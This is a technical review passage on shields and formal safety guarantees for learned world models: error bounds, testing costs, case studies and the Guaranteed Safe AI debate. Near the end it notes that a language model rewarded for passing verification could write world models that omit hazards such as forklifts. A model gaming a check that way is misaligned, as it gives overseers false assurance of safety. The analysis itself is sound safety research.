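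The comparison of returns is weaker evidence about failures. Suppose that in CartPole every step before a failure gives a reward of 0.5 and every later step gives none. The return is then 50 · (1 − D), where D is the discounted failure probability, so a difference of 3.71 in return corresponds to a difference of 0.074 in D. The verified value of D is only 0.0317, so the real value could be more than three times as high.

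LunarLander's smaller difference in return does not rule out a substantial error in crash probability, because a crash changes the reward mainly at the last step. With rewards in this range, one step can change the return by at most 1, so a difference of 0.037 in return is compatible with a difference of at least 0.037 in discounted crash probability, about half the verified value of 0.0702. Errors in the return can also cancel, for example if the model makes crashes too rare but landings too slow. A comparison with how often the distilled policies actually failed would avoid these problems, but the table does not include one.

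### From one policy to a shield

Delgrange and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the distilled policy. This is because L_P averages the error over the states and actions in that policy's runs. A shield has to cover every compliant policy, including those that visit states the distilled policy rarely reaches.

Suppose the distilled policy for the platform robot steps forward beside the edge once in 10,000 steps, and the model's error there is 0.5. This adds only 0.00005 to L_P. If a retrained agent takes the same step three times in a run, its probability of falling could rise by as much as 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. A loss measured on the distilled policy does not protect against this increase if the shield allows the step.

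A shield would require knowing the worst error within each latent state that a compliant policy can reach, for every allowed action. Logs of random behaviour would not cover these cases well. With four allowed actions, a particular sequence of ten occurs by chance about once in a million attempts. The tests would therefore have to steer the robot towards rarely visited latent states.

The safety computation would also have to change, because the failure values in the table are for one policy in the latent model, whereas a shield needs the highest failure probability that any compliant policy can produce. This change is easier, since the same kind of algorithm can take a maximum over the allowed actions at each step.

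The latent actions restrict a shield further. In LunarLander, the agent controls the engines with two continuous numbers, but WAE-MDP replaces them with three latent actions, which it learns by imitating the original policy. A shield built on this model can certify only those three actions in each latent state. The guarantee does not cover an agent that sets the engines freely, even if its settings are close to a certified action.

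If the distilled policy instead serves as a backup that takes over whenever the agent proposes an uncertified action, it could start from a state it would rarely have reached by itself. The error there may be far above its average.

### Joining room policies under a planner

Changing the policy changes where the robot goes, and the same problem arises when a robot combines several policies. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) consider environments such as a warehouse with moving forklifts. Engineers supply a map of the rooms, but nobody has a model of what happens inside them. For each room and exit, an agent learns a latent model and a policy for leaving by that exit without an accident. Training alternates between improving the model and improving the policy, so no separate distillation is needed.

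A planner chooses an exit each time the robot enters a room. Its choice may need to depend on which room the robot came from, because a policy that works from one entrance may fail from another. The planner therefore uses a small model with one state for each way of entering each room. The model's transition probabilities come from the discounted success values of the room policies. With discounting, a robot that spends i steps in one room and j in the next receives the weight γ^i · γ^j = γ^(i+j), the same as for one run of i + j steps. The model's size depends on the map, not on how complicated the rooms are.

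Delgrange and colleagues first turn the average bound into one for the start of a run. If ξ is the fraction of steps spent in the state that restarts an episode, then 1/ξ is the average length of an episode, and the gap in discounted success probability is at most

L_P / (ξ · (1 − γ)).

The bound doesn't need the factor 1/(1 − γ) if the property is always settled within one episode. The earlier coupling argument then bounds the gap by the expected sum of the one-step errors over an episode, which equals L_P/ξ. At γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 times smaller than the one with the factor.

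Losses measured in separate rooms do not simply carry over to the whole building, because the planner changes how the robot enters each room. A policy trained with the robot arriving while the forklifts are far away may now start with one just inside the door. The 2024 version of the paper bounds the loss of the combined system by

L_I + (κ / c) · (average loss of the rooms).

L_I is the error in predicting the latent state in which the robot enters the next room. The number c is the smallest share, over all rooms and exits, of steps that neither leave the room nor restart the episode. The factor κ accounts for the change in entry-state probabilities between training and the planner. It is the largest ratio, in either direction, between an entry state's probability in training and its probability under the planner, raised to the power of the number of states.

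This exponent makes the bound impractical. With 200 states and entry probabilities that differ by at most a factor of 1.1, κ is about 190 million. The grid rooms in the experiments have far more than 200 states.

For tasks that end within one episode, the coupling argument again gives a better bound. The expected sum of errors during a visit to a room is an average over the entry states, so if the planner makes no entry state more than r times as likely as in training, the sum grows by at most a factor of r. Suppose a delivery crosses five rooms in 20 steps each, with a loss of 0.0001 per step and r = 2. The rooms then add at most 5 × 2 × 20 × 0.0001 = 0.02 to the risk, and the errors in predicting the five entrances add to that. This works only if every entry state the planner uses also occurred in training, since otherwise r is infinite.

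The experiments in the 2024 version used grids of rooms, and each room had 20 by 20 cells and moving adversaries. Delgrange and colleagues trained only four policies, one per direction, and reused them in every room. The measured losses were 0.50 for right, 0.78 for left, 0.50 for up and 0.48 for down. At γ = 0.99, even the smallest loss gives a bound of about 48 within a room, before any factor for combining rooms. Some adversaries move at random, so the one-sample estimate may well be far above the true loss.

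The 2024 version also compares the latent model's predictions with measured results. The agent loses a life when it meets an adversary or runs out of time, and the episode ends in failure when it has no lives left. The measured results are averages over 30 runs for each of several random seeds.

| Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Measured success rate | Discounted success in the model | Discounted success measured |
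|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 23 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 47 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The controllers are useful up to 25 rooms, where they reach a distant goal about half the time. The model predicts their performance poorly and overestimates it in every case. With three lives in nine rooms, the predicted value is 43 times the measured one.

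Part of this error may concern speed rather than safety. In that same setting, a discounted value of 0.010 with a success rate of 0.70 means successful runs took more than 400 steps on average. The model's value of 0.434 is possible only if some of its runs succeed within 83 steps. Arriving late and never arriving both lower the discounted value, so an operator cannot use these figures to determine how far the model underestimates collisions.

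The 2025 version adds a second case study, in which the agent sees images from the video game Doom, and states that the predicted values are close to the observed ones. That would be a clear improvement on the 2024 results, but the agreement would still be evidence only about one planner and its room policies. For a shield that let the agent choose its own route and actions, we would again need to know the errors in the places those choices lead to.

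## Setting the shield's threshold to absorb the error

Suppose tests have now covered every latent state and action that the platform robot's shield allows. They put the one-step error at 0.0004 or less, and with 99% confidence sampling error adds no more than 0.0002 to that. Over 50 steps, the model's errors can then add at most 0.03 to the risk of a fall. The operator's limit is 0.05, so the shield may allow a risk of 0.02 in the model:

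0.05 = 0.02 + 50 × 0.0004 + 50 × 0.0002.

The shield's threshold is the limit minus the errors, so an engineer has to measure the errors before setting it. Each further approximation adds another error to subtract. For example, if the tilt sensor might miss a fall in 0.5% of runs, the threshold drops to 0.015. The error bound of 0.0006 holds with 99% confidence, so the claim about the real robot does too.

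### When the error doubles

If the estimated error is 0.0008 instead of 0.0004, the total rises to 0.07 and something has to give:

| Change | Modelled risk | Model error | Sampling error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Stricter shield | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Horizon of 30 steps | 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited test data | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.06 |
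| Four times the test data and a stricter shield | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

A stricter shield alone would have to forbid every action that carries any risk of a fall in the model, which would probably keep the robot away from the edge altogether. A shorter horizon works only if the robot can finish its delivery in 30 steps. Splitting a 50-step delivery into two runs doesn't help, because the risks of the two runs add up.

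More test data reduces only the sampling error, and halving that error takes four times as much data, by Hoeffding's inequality. To reduce the model error, the engineer would have to fit a better model, perhaps one with more latent states, and then test it on fresh data.

Here, tightening the shield only removes policies from a set that the error bound already covers, so the bound stays valid. If the bound were an average over one policy's runs, the engineer would have to measure it again, because a stricter shield changes which states that policy visits.

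If the error varies between latent states, the shield can add the error ē(z, a) of each action to the modelled fall risk and keep the expected total over a run within 0.05. The real risk then also stays within 0.05, by the coupling argument. This lets the robot take more modelled risk where the model is accurate than where it is poor.

### Approximate model-based shielding

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield checks every action with an error margin, ε. Before the agent acts, the shield simulates m futures in the world model, each starting with the proposed action and continuing with the agent's current policy. The next n steps must be safe with probability at least 1 − Δ, so the shield accepts the action only if the share of safe futures is at least 1 − Δ + ε. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations chooses the action.

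Half of the margin ε covers the simulation and half covers the model. By Hoeffding's inequality, the simulated share is within ε/2 of the model's exact value with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ).

The other half requires a one-step error of at most ε/(2n) at every state, once the ε/n in their theorem is corrected as described earlier.

In the Atari experiments, Δ was 0.1, ε was 0.09, n was 30 and m was 512, so the shield accepted an action only if at least 507 of the 512 futures were safe. The formula gives these settings a confidence of only about 75% per check, and 99% would take about 1,300 futures. However, Hoeffding's inequality is very loose for probabilities near 1. If the model's violation probability were 0.055, the highest value that leaves half of ε for model error, the chance of five or fewer violations in 512 futures would be less than one in ten million.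 Simulation error is negligible here, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on the model's accuracy.

These settings require a one-step error of at most 0.0015 at every state. Goodall and Belardinelli assume this and never measure the error. They note that training the world model reduces an upper bound on the error, but they don't show how low the error gets. They also suggest that only the states relevant to safety may need an accurate model. For small systems, they state that visiting each state and taking each action there (|S|²/α²) · ln(2|A||S|/δ) times is enough to bound the error by α, where |A| is the number of actions. For the platform robot, with 200 latent states, four actions, α = 0.0006 and 99% confidence, the formula gives more than a trillion visits for each action in a state.

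The theorem also leaves out part of the Atari shield. The world model simulates only 15 of the 30 steps, and two neural networks called safety critics estimate the cost of what follows. The margin does not account for the critics' errors. The theorem also does not limit the risk while the backup policy is acting. Passing the check does not limit the risk of a whole run either, because the agent can pass it again at every step.

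The experiments counted violations during 10 million steps of training, with one random seed. The world-model agent, DreamerV3, ran in three forms: alone, with the shield, and with a penalty for violations in its reward:

| Game | Alone | With the shield | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 |
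| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by between 21% and 97%, and the best scores were about as high or higher. In Enduro, however, two agents with neither a world model nor a shield had even fewer violations.

These counts can't confirm the guarantee. In Enduro, the shielded agent averaged about 0.4 violations per 30 steps, while Δ allowed only a 0.1 probability of any violation in that span. This doesn't refute the theorem, because violations can cluster and the counts include early training, when the world model and backup policy were still poor.

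For continuous control, Goodall and Belardinelli found that the agent and the shield could fight over the robot. The agent kept proposing the fast route through an unsafe area, and the shield kept braking. They therefore added penalties that teach the agent to avoid such routes. In three simulated driving tasks, with five seeds each, the shielded agents had roughly 40% to 60% fewer violations than DreamerV3 with a penalty alone, but earned less reward:

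| Task | Violations, three shielded versions | Violations, penalty alone |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 to 13,937 | 24,996 |
| PointGoal2 | 29,720 to 30,839 | 52,157 |
| CarGoal1 | 11,423 to 14,500 | 28,639 |

Their guarantee for continuous systems assumes a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence at every state. They call this assumption "quite strong", and the main text gives no measured value for the divergence. With the Atari settings, the limit would be 0.0000045.

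### RECREG and its recovery policy

RECREG, the later framework by Goodall and Belardinelli, handles regular safety properties. A safety property is regular if a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can recognise its bad prefixes. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, one rule requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which an automaton with 31 states can enforce by counting the steps. Once the automaton's state is part of the system's state, every regular safety property takes the form "never reach these states".

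The agent trains a task policy to earn reward and a recovery policy to avoid violations. For each action the task policy proposes, the shield computes the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the recovery policy. If this probability is below a step budget ε_t, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the recovery policy acts. RECREG's first theorem states that the risk of the whole run stays within ε if the step budgets add up to at most ε and the recovery policy's own risk from the start is below ε.

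These conditions are not quite enough, because the recovery policy's risk comes on top of the step budgets. Suppose ε is 0.05 and each of 50 steps has a budget of 0.001. The robot's first step off the loading point carries an unavoidable risk of 0.04, after which it could safely stand still. The first action fails its test, so the recovery policy takes over and runs the 0.04 risk anyway. At each of the other 49 steps, the task policy takes an action with a risk of 0.00099, which passes the test. The total risk is about 0.085. The conclusion holds if the recovery policy's starting risk and the step budgets add up to at most ε.

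When the model is learned by counting transitions, the shield has to reserve a part ε′ of each step budget for model error. The one-step error may be at most ε′/H, where H is now the lookahead of each test. The lookahead must be long enough that if an action's eventual risk exceeds its budget, its risk within H steps does too.

For the platform robot, this requirement is much stricter than the budget at the start of this section. With a step budget of 0.001, half of it reserved, and a lookahead of 50, the one-step error may be at most 0.00001, a sixtieth of the earlier 0.0006. RECREG's formula requires a number of visits proportional to (H/ε′)², so the stricter limit takes 3,600 times as much data. The limit is this strict because each of the 50 tests reserves enough for 50 steps of model error, which counts the same error many times. Proving first that the shield keeps the whole run's risk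 in the model within 0.02, and then adding the model error once, needs less data.

Goodall and Belardinelli find equal step budgets too cautious in practice. They describe a running budget that falls only by the risk of a violation at the next step. Taken literally, this rule doesn't account for delayed risk. Suppose a step leaves the robot tipping over with probability 0.04, and a tipping robot falls one step later. The step has no immediate risk, so the budget stays at 0.05 and the shield allows the same step again. After five such steps, there is a 0.18 probability that the robot has fallen or is about to fall.

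In experiments on small simulated environments, with ten seeds each, RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all cases. It fell short mainly in the larger environments. With known dynamics, it earned more reward than ProbShield, a shield that divides the budget among the possible next states, in four environments. In one of these, a media-streaming task, RECREG's measured safety was 0.951 ± 0.009, against a requirement of 0.96. In another, ProbShield fell slightly short, with 0.985 ± 0.006 against a requirement of 0.99.

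In Seaquest, a version of RECREG built on DreamerV3 earned more reward than the other methods and had few violations. For one of the two rules tested, the unshielded agent also had few violations, because following that rule is nearly the same as playing well.

The main text reports no measured model error for any of these experiments. Measuring it would have been easy in the small environments by comparing the learned transition probabilities with the true ones, which RECREG's known-dynamics version already uses.

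### Shielding against the worst model in a set

A shield can also account for the error in its model instead of subtracting it from the threshold. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each predicted distribution with a set of distributions, and their shield assumes that an adversary picks the worst member at every step. If the set contains everything within a total variation distance of 0.001 of the prediction, the worst choice moves a probability of up to 0.001 from the safest next states to the most dangerous one. Repeating this calculation backwards from the last step gives the worst-case risk of the whole run. The shield can then use the operator's full 0.05 as its limit, because the calculation already includes the error.

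They prove in their soundness theorem that every compliant policy meets the requirement in the real system if the set contains the true transition probabilities. This holds even if the set is wide, but a wide set makes the shield more restrictive, so a poor model reduces reward rather than safety.

The real system may have infinitely many states, as long as a known map reduces them to a finite safety abstraction. The shield reads only the abstract state and its own memory. The theorem requires merged states to behave alike, which a learned encoder will not achieve exactly. But if each set of distributions includes every distribution within the worst-case error α of the model's prediction, it includes the true distribution for every merged state and every mixture of these true distributions. The stand-in policy from the coupling argument then extends the guarantee to the real robot, even if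 the robot's agent reads the camera directly.

In the experiments, however, the sets cover only sampling error. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume a simulator that supplies samples for any state and action, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition probability. This interval comes from the exact binomial distribution, so it is valid for any number of samples. For the robot that slipped in 3 of 300 steps, the 99% interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.036.

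A complete model needs many intervals to hold at once. With 200 latent states and four actions, there are 160,000 possible transitions, so an overall confidence of 99% allows each interval a failure probability of about 0.00000006. A transition that never occurs in N samples may still have a probability of about 17/N. If a fall is an unseen transition at every step, keeping its contribution within 0.03 over 50 steps takes about 29,000 samples of each pair of latent state and action. Uncertainty about the robot's other movements adds to this.

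In some experiments on a slippery version of Pacman, small samples made the sets so wide that no policy could meet the requirement in the worst case, so no shield existed. As the number of samples grew, the shields became less restrictive and the reward approached that of a shield built on the true probabilities. The interval around each transition probability is measured from data, so the guarantee does not depend on an assumed error. The guarantee still requires either a list of the possible transitions or a known minimum probability for each of them.

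### Addition or the worst case

A chain of 50 steps shows what the worst-case calculation gains. Let the modelled failure risk be 0.0005 at each step where failure is possible in the model, and the one-step error 0.001:

| Where failure can happen | Worst case | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| At all 50 steps | 0.072 | 0.075 |
| At 5 steps, and known to be impossible at the rest | 0.0075 | 0.0525 |
| At 5 steps in the model, with nothing known about the rest | 0.051 | 0.0525 |

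In the first row, the worst-case risk per step is 0.0015, which gives a risk of 1 − 0.9985^50, or 0.072, over 50 steps. Adding 50 × 0.001 to the modelled risk of 0.025 gives 0.075. The results hardly differ because almost every error could cause a failure.

In the second row, the worst-case risk is 1 − 0.9985^5, or 0.0075. At the other 45 steps, the adversary can only move the robot between harmless states. Addition still includes 0.001 for each of these steps, which is enough to exceed the operator's limit. One could also reduce this amount manually by proving that errors at those steps are harmless, but the worst-case calculation does this automatically.

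The gain depends on knowing that failure is impossible at the other 45 steps. Without that knowledge, the adversary can assign failure a probability of 0.001 at each of those steps, which raises the worst-case risk to 0.051 (last row) and nearly eliminates the advantage. This case is more realistic for a learned encoder, because nobody has listed its possible transitions.

The worst-case method also needs a finite model with an explicit set for every state and action. Simulating futures from a world model doesn't identify the worst member of a set, so the shields built on DreamerV3 have to use addition.

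### Errors in perception

Scarbro and Mangal apply the same worst-case idea to sensors that misread the state. They assume the dynamics are known and build Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability of each reading in each state. The result is an interval POMDP, a Markov decision process with a hidden state and ranges for the reading probabilities. At run time, the shield tracks every belief, or probability distribution over states, that is consistent with the readings so far.

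In their small example, the probability that the system is in state 1 starts between 0.4 and 0.6. After one reading it lies between 0.54 and 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield has to assume 0.54. In general, it allows an action only if every belief gives a probability of at least β that the action is acceptable. An action counts as acceptable in a state if it keeps the system inside a chosen safe set with probability at least γ. With a confidence λ that comes from the data, the system therefore stays safe for H steps with probability at least

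(βγ)^H.

The guaranteed probability of safety shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. If β and γ are both 0.99, it is about 0.37 after 50 steps, far below the operator's 0.95. The bound is also pessimistic, because it counts every unacceptable action as a failure, even though many do no harm. Scarbro and Mangal acknowledge that it can become vacuous even when measured safety is high. In their 15-step pole-balancing task, γ was 1 and the largest β they tested was 0.95, so the guarantee was at most 0.46. At its best setting, every shield still kept between 97% and 99% of runs safe.

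Other tasks were harder. In a simulated aircraft-taxiing task based on real perception data, the shield with the guarantee failed in 25.5% of runs at the setting with the fewest failures, and in another 21.5% it blocked every action, leaving the aircraft stuck. In a grid with obstacles, it reduced failures to 6% but left 80% of runs stuck. The belief calculation was too slow for the two largest tasks, and a faster version based on sampling lacks the guarantee.

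Scarbro and Mangal estimate the perception error from data in the taxiing and pole-balancing tasks. They don't estimate the error from dividing continuous states into cells, although the pole-balancing model has only three intervals per variable. They suggest that γ could account for a bound on this error. For the platform robot, a one-step error of 0.0006 would lower γ from 1 to 0.9994, adding about 0.03 to the risk over 50 steps. To keep the total risk within 0.05, β would then have to be about 0.9996.

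## Judging a transferred guarantee against direct testing

An operator could run the shielded robot and count its falls instead of measuring the model's error. If the true risk of a fall per episode were 0.05 or more, the probability of 59 independent episodes without a fall would be at most 0.95^59, which is just under 0.05. So 59 clean episodes put the risk below 0.05 with 95% confidence. Matching the 99% confidence in the operator's claim would take 90 clean episodes.

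A robot with a true risk of 0.02 has only a 30% chance of completing 59 episodes without a fall. An operator who wants such robots to pass can plan a longer test that allows some falls. Nine or fewer falls in 311 episodes would also show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.05, and the same robot would have about a 90% chance of passing that test.

### The cost of measuring the model instead

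Suppose the operator reserves half of the 0.03 allowance for sampling error, which comes to 0.0003 per step. By the formula of Delgrange and colleagues, which rests on Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the average one-step error that closely with 95% confidence takes

T ≥ ln(4/0.05) / (2 × 0.0003²) ≈ 24 million steps,

or some 490,000 episodes of 50 steps.

Much of this data is needed only because Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that vary as much as numbers between 0 and 1 can. Even the direct test would need about 600 clean episodes under this inequality. But scores with a low average cannot vary much, because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 never exceeds their average. Bernstein's inequality uses this fact. With it, if the measured average is 0.0003, ruling out a true average above 0.0006 takes about 68,000 steps. In the best case, where the model is deterministic and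 makes no wrong predictions during the test, 5,000 steps are enough.

| Route | Evidence | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test | No falls | 59 |
| Direct test | At most nine falls | 311 |
| Model error, Hoeffding | Any measured average | 490,000 |
| Model error, Bernstein | Measured average of 0.0003 | 1,400 |
| Model error, exact count | Deterministic model, no wrong prediction | 100 |

The direct test needs fewer episodes than even the last row, because the whole 0.05 is available to it, while only 0.03 is available for the model's errors. The last two rows also require a robot with almost no randomness, because random outcomes raise even a perfect model's one-sample score.

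Direct testing takes many episodes when failures must be very rare, since showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit requires about 3 divided by that limit episodes without a failure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that argues for basing AI safety on proofs about world models, gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure, and 95% confidence that the rate is lower takes three million.

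Using a learned model does not by itself reduce the amount of testing needed. For a limit of one fall in a million episodes of 50 steps, the model's one-step error could be at most 0.00000002. Confirming that takes 150 million steps without a wrong prediction, or three million episodes, the same number as direct testing. A model needs less data than direct testing only if some of its accuracy comes from another source, such as known physics.

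### What the model route offers in return

One error estimate covers every property that can be decided from a run's labels, including rules the operator adds later. A test log can also cover many properties if it records the right facts, which reduces this advantage. For 100 properties chosen in advance, 149 episodes without any violation bound all the risks at once. The advantage is greater for longer runs if the estimate is a worst-case error, because doubling the horizon only doubles the error term. A log of 50-step episodes has no data on step 51, and an average error over 50-step runs doesn't cover that step either.

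A worst-case error also covers every compliant policy, while a direct test covers only the version of the agent tested. An agent that learns continually changes after every update, so nobody could test every version. But the complete model calculated earlier needs 20 billion steps, or 400 million episodes. That is enough to test more than four million successive policies directly, and the data would still miss errors at rarely visited real states. The averaged bounds do not carry over to new policies, because each one needs a new average.

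With a worst-case error, the operator can also compute a risk before the robot first runs a policy near the edge. The averaged bounds don't allow this, because their data must come from runs of that policy. If the real risk is 0.02, collecting 490,000 episodes means about 9,800 falls. The 1,400 episodes needed for the Bernstein bound would involve about 28 falls, and the direct test about one.

Finally, a model can help explain a failure. Sorting errors by latent state shows where the model is wrong, and a model checker can list the sequences of actions that contribute most to the risk. An average alone doesn't show where the errors occur, but the operator can recover some of that information by sorting the same log. A direct test gives recordings of a few falls, which may be enough to find an obvious cause.

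### A reviewer's checks

These differences suggest an order for examining a published guarantee, starting with what it claims, because an accurate error bound is of no use if the proof is about a different event from the one of interest.

| Check | Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Does the proof cover the event in the headline, with a stated horizon and starting state? | The proof concerns permitted actions or a discounted value, and the headline concerns accidents |
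| Policies | Which policies does the bound cover? | The error comes from one policy's runs, and the claim covers any agent |
| Labels | What decides, apart from the encoder, whether a failure has happened? | The encoder supplies the only record of failures |
| Measured error | What is the error on fresh data? | A training loss or an assumed value takes its place |
| Distribution | Which states and actions does the test data contain, and how often? | The data comes from a different policy, or weights all inputs equally |
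| Lipschitz constants | Where do they come from? | Samples alone supply them, or failure starts at a hard boundary with no margin |
| Arithmetic | Do the modelled risk, the model error over the whole horizon and the sampling error fit within the limit? | The total exceeds the limit, or even 1, as it did for WAE-MDP |
| Change | What has changed since the data collection? | The claim names no conditions under which it lapses |

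The distribution is especially suspect when an agent plans with the model. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The agent then encounters the model's errors more often than they would appear in a random log.

### Eighteen clean episodes on a real robot

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) tested a shield on a physical wheeled robot. In their design, FEARL, a large neural network interprets the task and passes a short list of numbers, the context, to a small network. The small network also reads distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR) and chooses whether to turn left, turn right or drive forward. A verification program looks for regions of the small network's inputs where the network never chooses a forbidden action,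 whatever the context. Outside those regions, a shield checks each action and replaces forbidden ones.

Over 18 episodes in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres, the shielded robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. With the shield off, it reached the goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of episodes.

Eighteen episodes without a collision put the collision risk below about 15% with 95% confidence, or below 23% with 99% confidence. They support a limit of 0.05 with only 60% confidence. They are better evidence that the shield helps. The 27.8% collision rate without the shield corresponds to five collisions in 18 episodes, and if the shield made no difference, the probability that all five would occur in the unshielded half would be only about 0.02.

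The formal part of the claim fails the check on the property because no model of the robot's motion connects obeying the verified rules with avoiding a collision. The rules forbid certain actions when LiDAR readings are at or below 0.2 metres. As Corsi and colleagues write them, each rule applies only when at least two neighbouring readings are that low, so a chair leg that blocks a single ray triggers none of them. When obstacles are close on both sides, the rules together forbid all three actions.

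FEARL does well on policies. Its certificate holds for every possible context, so a mistaken or retrained large network cannot invalidate it. Retraining the small network would require a new verification.

The labels depend entirely on the scanner. If a ray returns no valid reading, the software sets it to 3 metres, the value for open space, so an obstacle the laser misses looks like a clear path. The edge of the delivery robot's platform would also look clear, because a horizontal laser passes over a drop. The software also averages three to five scans, taken at about ten per second, which delays its response to a person who steps in front of the robot.

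There is no learned model of the dynamics, and hence no one-step error to measure, but the verification program has an error of its own. For the hardware version, it certified 77.1% of the input space and allowed up to 0.5% of that part to contain forbidden choices, with a confidence of 97.6%. Corsi and colleagues prove that the rate of forbidden actions per step is then at most

0.005 × 0.771 × d̄,

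where d̄ compares how densely the robot visits its most common inputs with how densely it would visit them if it spread its time evenly over the input space. Here the distribution matters a great deal. If each of the 11 LiDAR readings stayed within half of its range, d̄ would be at least 2^11, or 2,048, and the bound would be about 8, which gives no information about a rate that cannot exceed 1. Checking the rules at every step would remove this term, and it would take little work, since they only compare 11 distances with 0.2 metres. Corsi and colleagues limit the checks to the uncertified regions partly to save computation and partly to limit how often the shield can interfere with the task.

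The bound uses no Lipschitz constant, but a proof about collisions would need a similar limit on how far the robot can travel before it responds. In simulation, it moves at most about 6 cm per step. On hardware, the limit would also depend on the delay from averaging and the wheels' real behaviour.

Corsi and colleagues did not repeat the verification for the physical robot. The rules themselves did not need it, because the network and its input range stayed the same, but the robot's surroundings changed. The shield replaced at most about 1% of actions in the simulated indoor tasks but intervened in 7.8% of steps on hardware. The hardware test also used a different policy, without a map, so the move to reality may not be the only cause of the increase. Either way, the clean simulated episodes cannot make up for the small number of real ones.

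### The dispute over verified world models

Dalrymple and colleagues propose requiring guarantees of this kind for far more capable systems. Above some threshold of risk, developers would have to supply a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The proposal ranks the options for each part, placing a trained black-box simulator at Level 1 of 5 for world models and a sound bound on the probability of failure at Level 9 of 10 for verifiers. A shield computed exactly on a learned latent model therefore tends to combine a strong verifier with a weak world model.

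Dalrymple and colleagues transfer the guarantee from the model to the world using the simplest form of the coupling bound, which assumes that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. They take ε as given, but for a learned model, most of the effort goes into obtaining it.

Critics have focused on this point. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather put the effort into analysing specific threats directly. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can at best cover rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods. In his example, engineers verified properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover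 on Mars, but this did not guarantee the landing, which could still have failed because of a broken transistor.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but says that the model only has to be cautious rather than exact. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the temperature. It also proposes short time horizons, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down, and a monitor that switches to a backup controller when observations no longer match the model.

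Both sides are partly right about the platform robot. Dickson's description fits its guarantee, which covers a rough model for 50 steps. But perfect proofs and loose estimates are not the only options, because a measured error can turn a proof about the model into a bound on real falls, with a stated confidence. Hatfield-Dodds is right about a single fixed policy, for which using the model replaces a test of 59 episodes with a harder measurement. A cautious model helps only if someone can show that its ranges contain the truth, and for a learned encoder that requires the same measurement. Monitoring could detect a large error within a few hundred steps, such as on the wet floor, where slips are six times as frequent as predicted. It misses small errors, since it would need about 300,000 steps to distinguish the modelled slip probability of 0.01 from 0.0106, the most that the operator's allowance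 permits.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if no sufficiently accurate world model is possible, then presumably no method can ensure safety. This does not hold for a limit like 0.05, because the direct test gives a bound without any model, assuming only that the test episodes are independent and resemble later ones. The argument is stronger for disasters that must not happen even once, because nobody can run millions of trials of those.

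Safeguarded AI, the main public programme in this area, has changed course. Dalrymple directed it at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA (2025) announced that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems built to use the programme's verification tools and would broaden the tools instead, because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. It cancelled an £18 million strand, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. In a later update, ARIA moved the applications work from physical systems with quantitative guarantees towards cybersecurity. The reason ARIA gave in 2025 was the pace of AI, so the change is not evidence that the guarantees failed, but the programme now puts less effort into the step from a model to a physical machine.

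*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda aimed at that step. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error are "conservative and often static". In his example, a delivery agent trained in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe but has no data on the forklifts there. Delgrange wants the agent to update a local error estimate as it gathers data, treat poorly covered routes as uncertified, and plan less far ahead where the model is unreliable. This would address the main weakness of the averaged bounds, but the paper reports no experiments, and local estimates need even more data per state than an average does.

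In another part of the programme, a language model writes small world models as programs, and a verifier checks them against the specification. Delgrange suggests training the language model by rewarding it when its programs pass. This reward would need a separate test of whether the programs match the real system, because a program that leaves out the forklifts passes the safety check more easily than one that includes them.

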